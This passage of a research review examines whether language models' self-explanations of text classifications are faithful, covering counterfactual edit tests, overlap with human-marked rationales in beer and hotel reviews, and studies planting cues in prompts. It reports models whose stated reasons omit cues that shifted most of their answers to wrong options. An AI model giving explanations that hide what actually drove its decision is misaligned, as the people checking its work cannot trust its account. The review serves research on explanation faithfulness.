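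Passing is weak evidence too. A list of every opinion word plus the rating would pass no matter which of them the model used. A model could even pass by blanking out the whole review, though the researchers did not see this happen. Edited reviews have the same weakness, because any competent classifier will change its label if an edit reverses every opinion. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model could pass without any access to its own workings if it imitated people well enough both when labelling and when explaining. Small edits are the most useful for finding cues. If a model changes only "7/10" to "2/10" and its label reverses in a new chat, the rating affected the label, however the model came up with the edit.

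Later studies also use this kind of test. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it as its main measure for the same three kinds of explanation. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) finds that models of 2 to 8 billion parameters can produce faithful edits, but that users need to check each one. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models more often produce edits that change their own decisions. None of these results concerns a known spurious cue.

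### Agreement with human marks

In an appendix to their 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues compared rationales from llama-3.1-8b-instruct, a language model released in 2024, with those from their trained selectors. They prompted the model with two worked examples and, separately, fine-tuned it on labels but not on rationales. The table gives rationale F1, with FR plus the attacker as the trained selector. The hotel experiments used only the shorter rationale length.

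| Reviews | Llama, two examples | Llama, fine-tuned | Selector, about 10% of words | Selector, about 20% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 15.7 | 60.2 | 57.7 | 82.7 |
| Beer: smell | 20.6 | 59.8 | 66.9 | 71.2 |
| Beer: palate | 16.4 | 50.4 | 62.6 | 53.7 |
| Hotel: location | 51.6 | 46.8 | 57.3 | not tested |
| Hotel: service | 48.3 | 53.3 | 47.7 | not tested |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 41.1 | 39.9 | 39.4 | not tested |

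The large gap for beer appearance is mostly due to rationale length. People marked 18.5% of the words in those reviews. The fine-tuned Llama had a precision of 86.3% and a recall of 46.2%, so it selected about 18.5 × 46.2 / 86.3 ≈ 10% of the words. At that length, the selector scored slightly lower than Llama. Liu and colleagues did not limit the length of Llama's rationales because language models count poorly. They fairly describe the results as comparable overall, and a small model trained for one task costs less.

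These scores don't show whether Llama relied on a cue. The researchers reproduce one answer about a beer's appearance in which Llama, given two examples, cited "a very nice balance of the two styles" and a "nice bitter dry aftertaste". Human annotators had marked only the sentence about the beer's colour and head, so the overlap was zero. Llama may have misunderstood the question and listed everything favourable in the review. Or it may have judged the appearance from the praise for the taste, in which case the explanation was faithful and scored low because it revealed a shortcut.

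A high score is just as ambiguous, because a language model has learned from human writing which words people give as reasons. The beer reviews also came from Lei and colleagues' cleaned version, so they contained fewer cues. Liu and colleagues do not report how accurately Llama labelled the reviews, because many of its answers contained no clear label.

*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) directly compares explanations' agreement with people and their faithfulness, using SST and a set of texts about forced labour. Removing either the words people chose or the words the model chose strongly disrupted the model's predictions. A model could therefore do well on removal tests just by choosing the words a person would choose.

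Explanations that agree better with human marks can be less faithful to the model. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, prompts that used a rationale to guide the edit produced smaller edits that agreed better with human marks but changed the model's own decision less reliably. Someone who chose a prompt by its agreement with people would have chosen the less faithful one.

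### Planted cues and the reasons given

The most direct test is to plant a cue, confirm that it changes the answer, and count how often the explanation names it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) does this using 2,116 questions with fixed answer options rather than a sentiment task. A cue pointing to a wrong option increased how often three small models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The explanations attributed the answer to the cue on under 2% of questions for three of the four models tested, and on 6.4% for the fourth.

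Qwen3-8B mentioned the cue in 3.1% of the questions where it followed it and in 16.7% of those where it did not. A mention was therefore a misleading sign that the model had relied on the cue. The other two models with separately reported figures rarely mentioned the cue, whether or not they followed it.

Such counts depend on what qualifies as naming a cue. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies a strict rule to a hint from a professor, counting an answer only if it makes clear that the hint led to the choice. Mentioning the hint and then choosing another option does not count. The paper also argues that written reasoning can be faithful "without hint verbalization", as its subtitle puts it. This is a reasonable objection to treating every omission as a false explanation, since an explanation can leave out one influence and still describe others correctly. But if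 a cue moves most answers to a wrong option, an explanation that never mentions the cue does little to help find it.

A hint that names an answer is also easier to describe than a pattern the model has picked up from examples. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024) studies something closer to the second case, using prompts that contain short texts labelled by a simple hidden rule, such as whether a particular word is repeated. The researchers selected rules that closely matched how the models labelled the texts, then asked the models to state them. Models of the time could state only a small fraction. The researchers had chosen the difficulty with this low success rate in mind, so the fraction does not estimate how often models can describe their own rules in general. The rules were also the actual task, whereas a spurious cue competes with a more obvious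 explanation.

No published study appears to have planted a cue in sentiment data and counted how often a language model's explanation names it. Tang and colleagues' set-up could be extended to do this in a few steps. A researcher could put "This is a shortcut." in the positive examples of a prompt, find the negative reviews that the model labels positive only when they contain that sentence, and ask the model to explain each label. The sentence certainly affected these labels, so an explanation that cites only the reviewer's opinions would be incomplete. Repeating the questions with unaltered examples in the prompt would show how often the model mentions such an odd sentence even when it has no link to the label.
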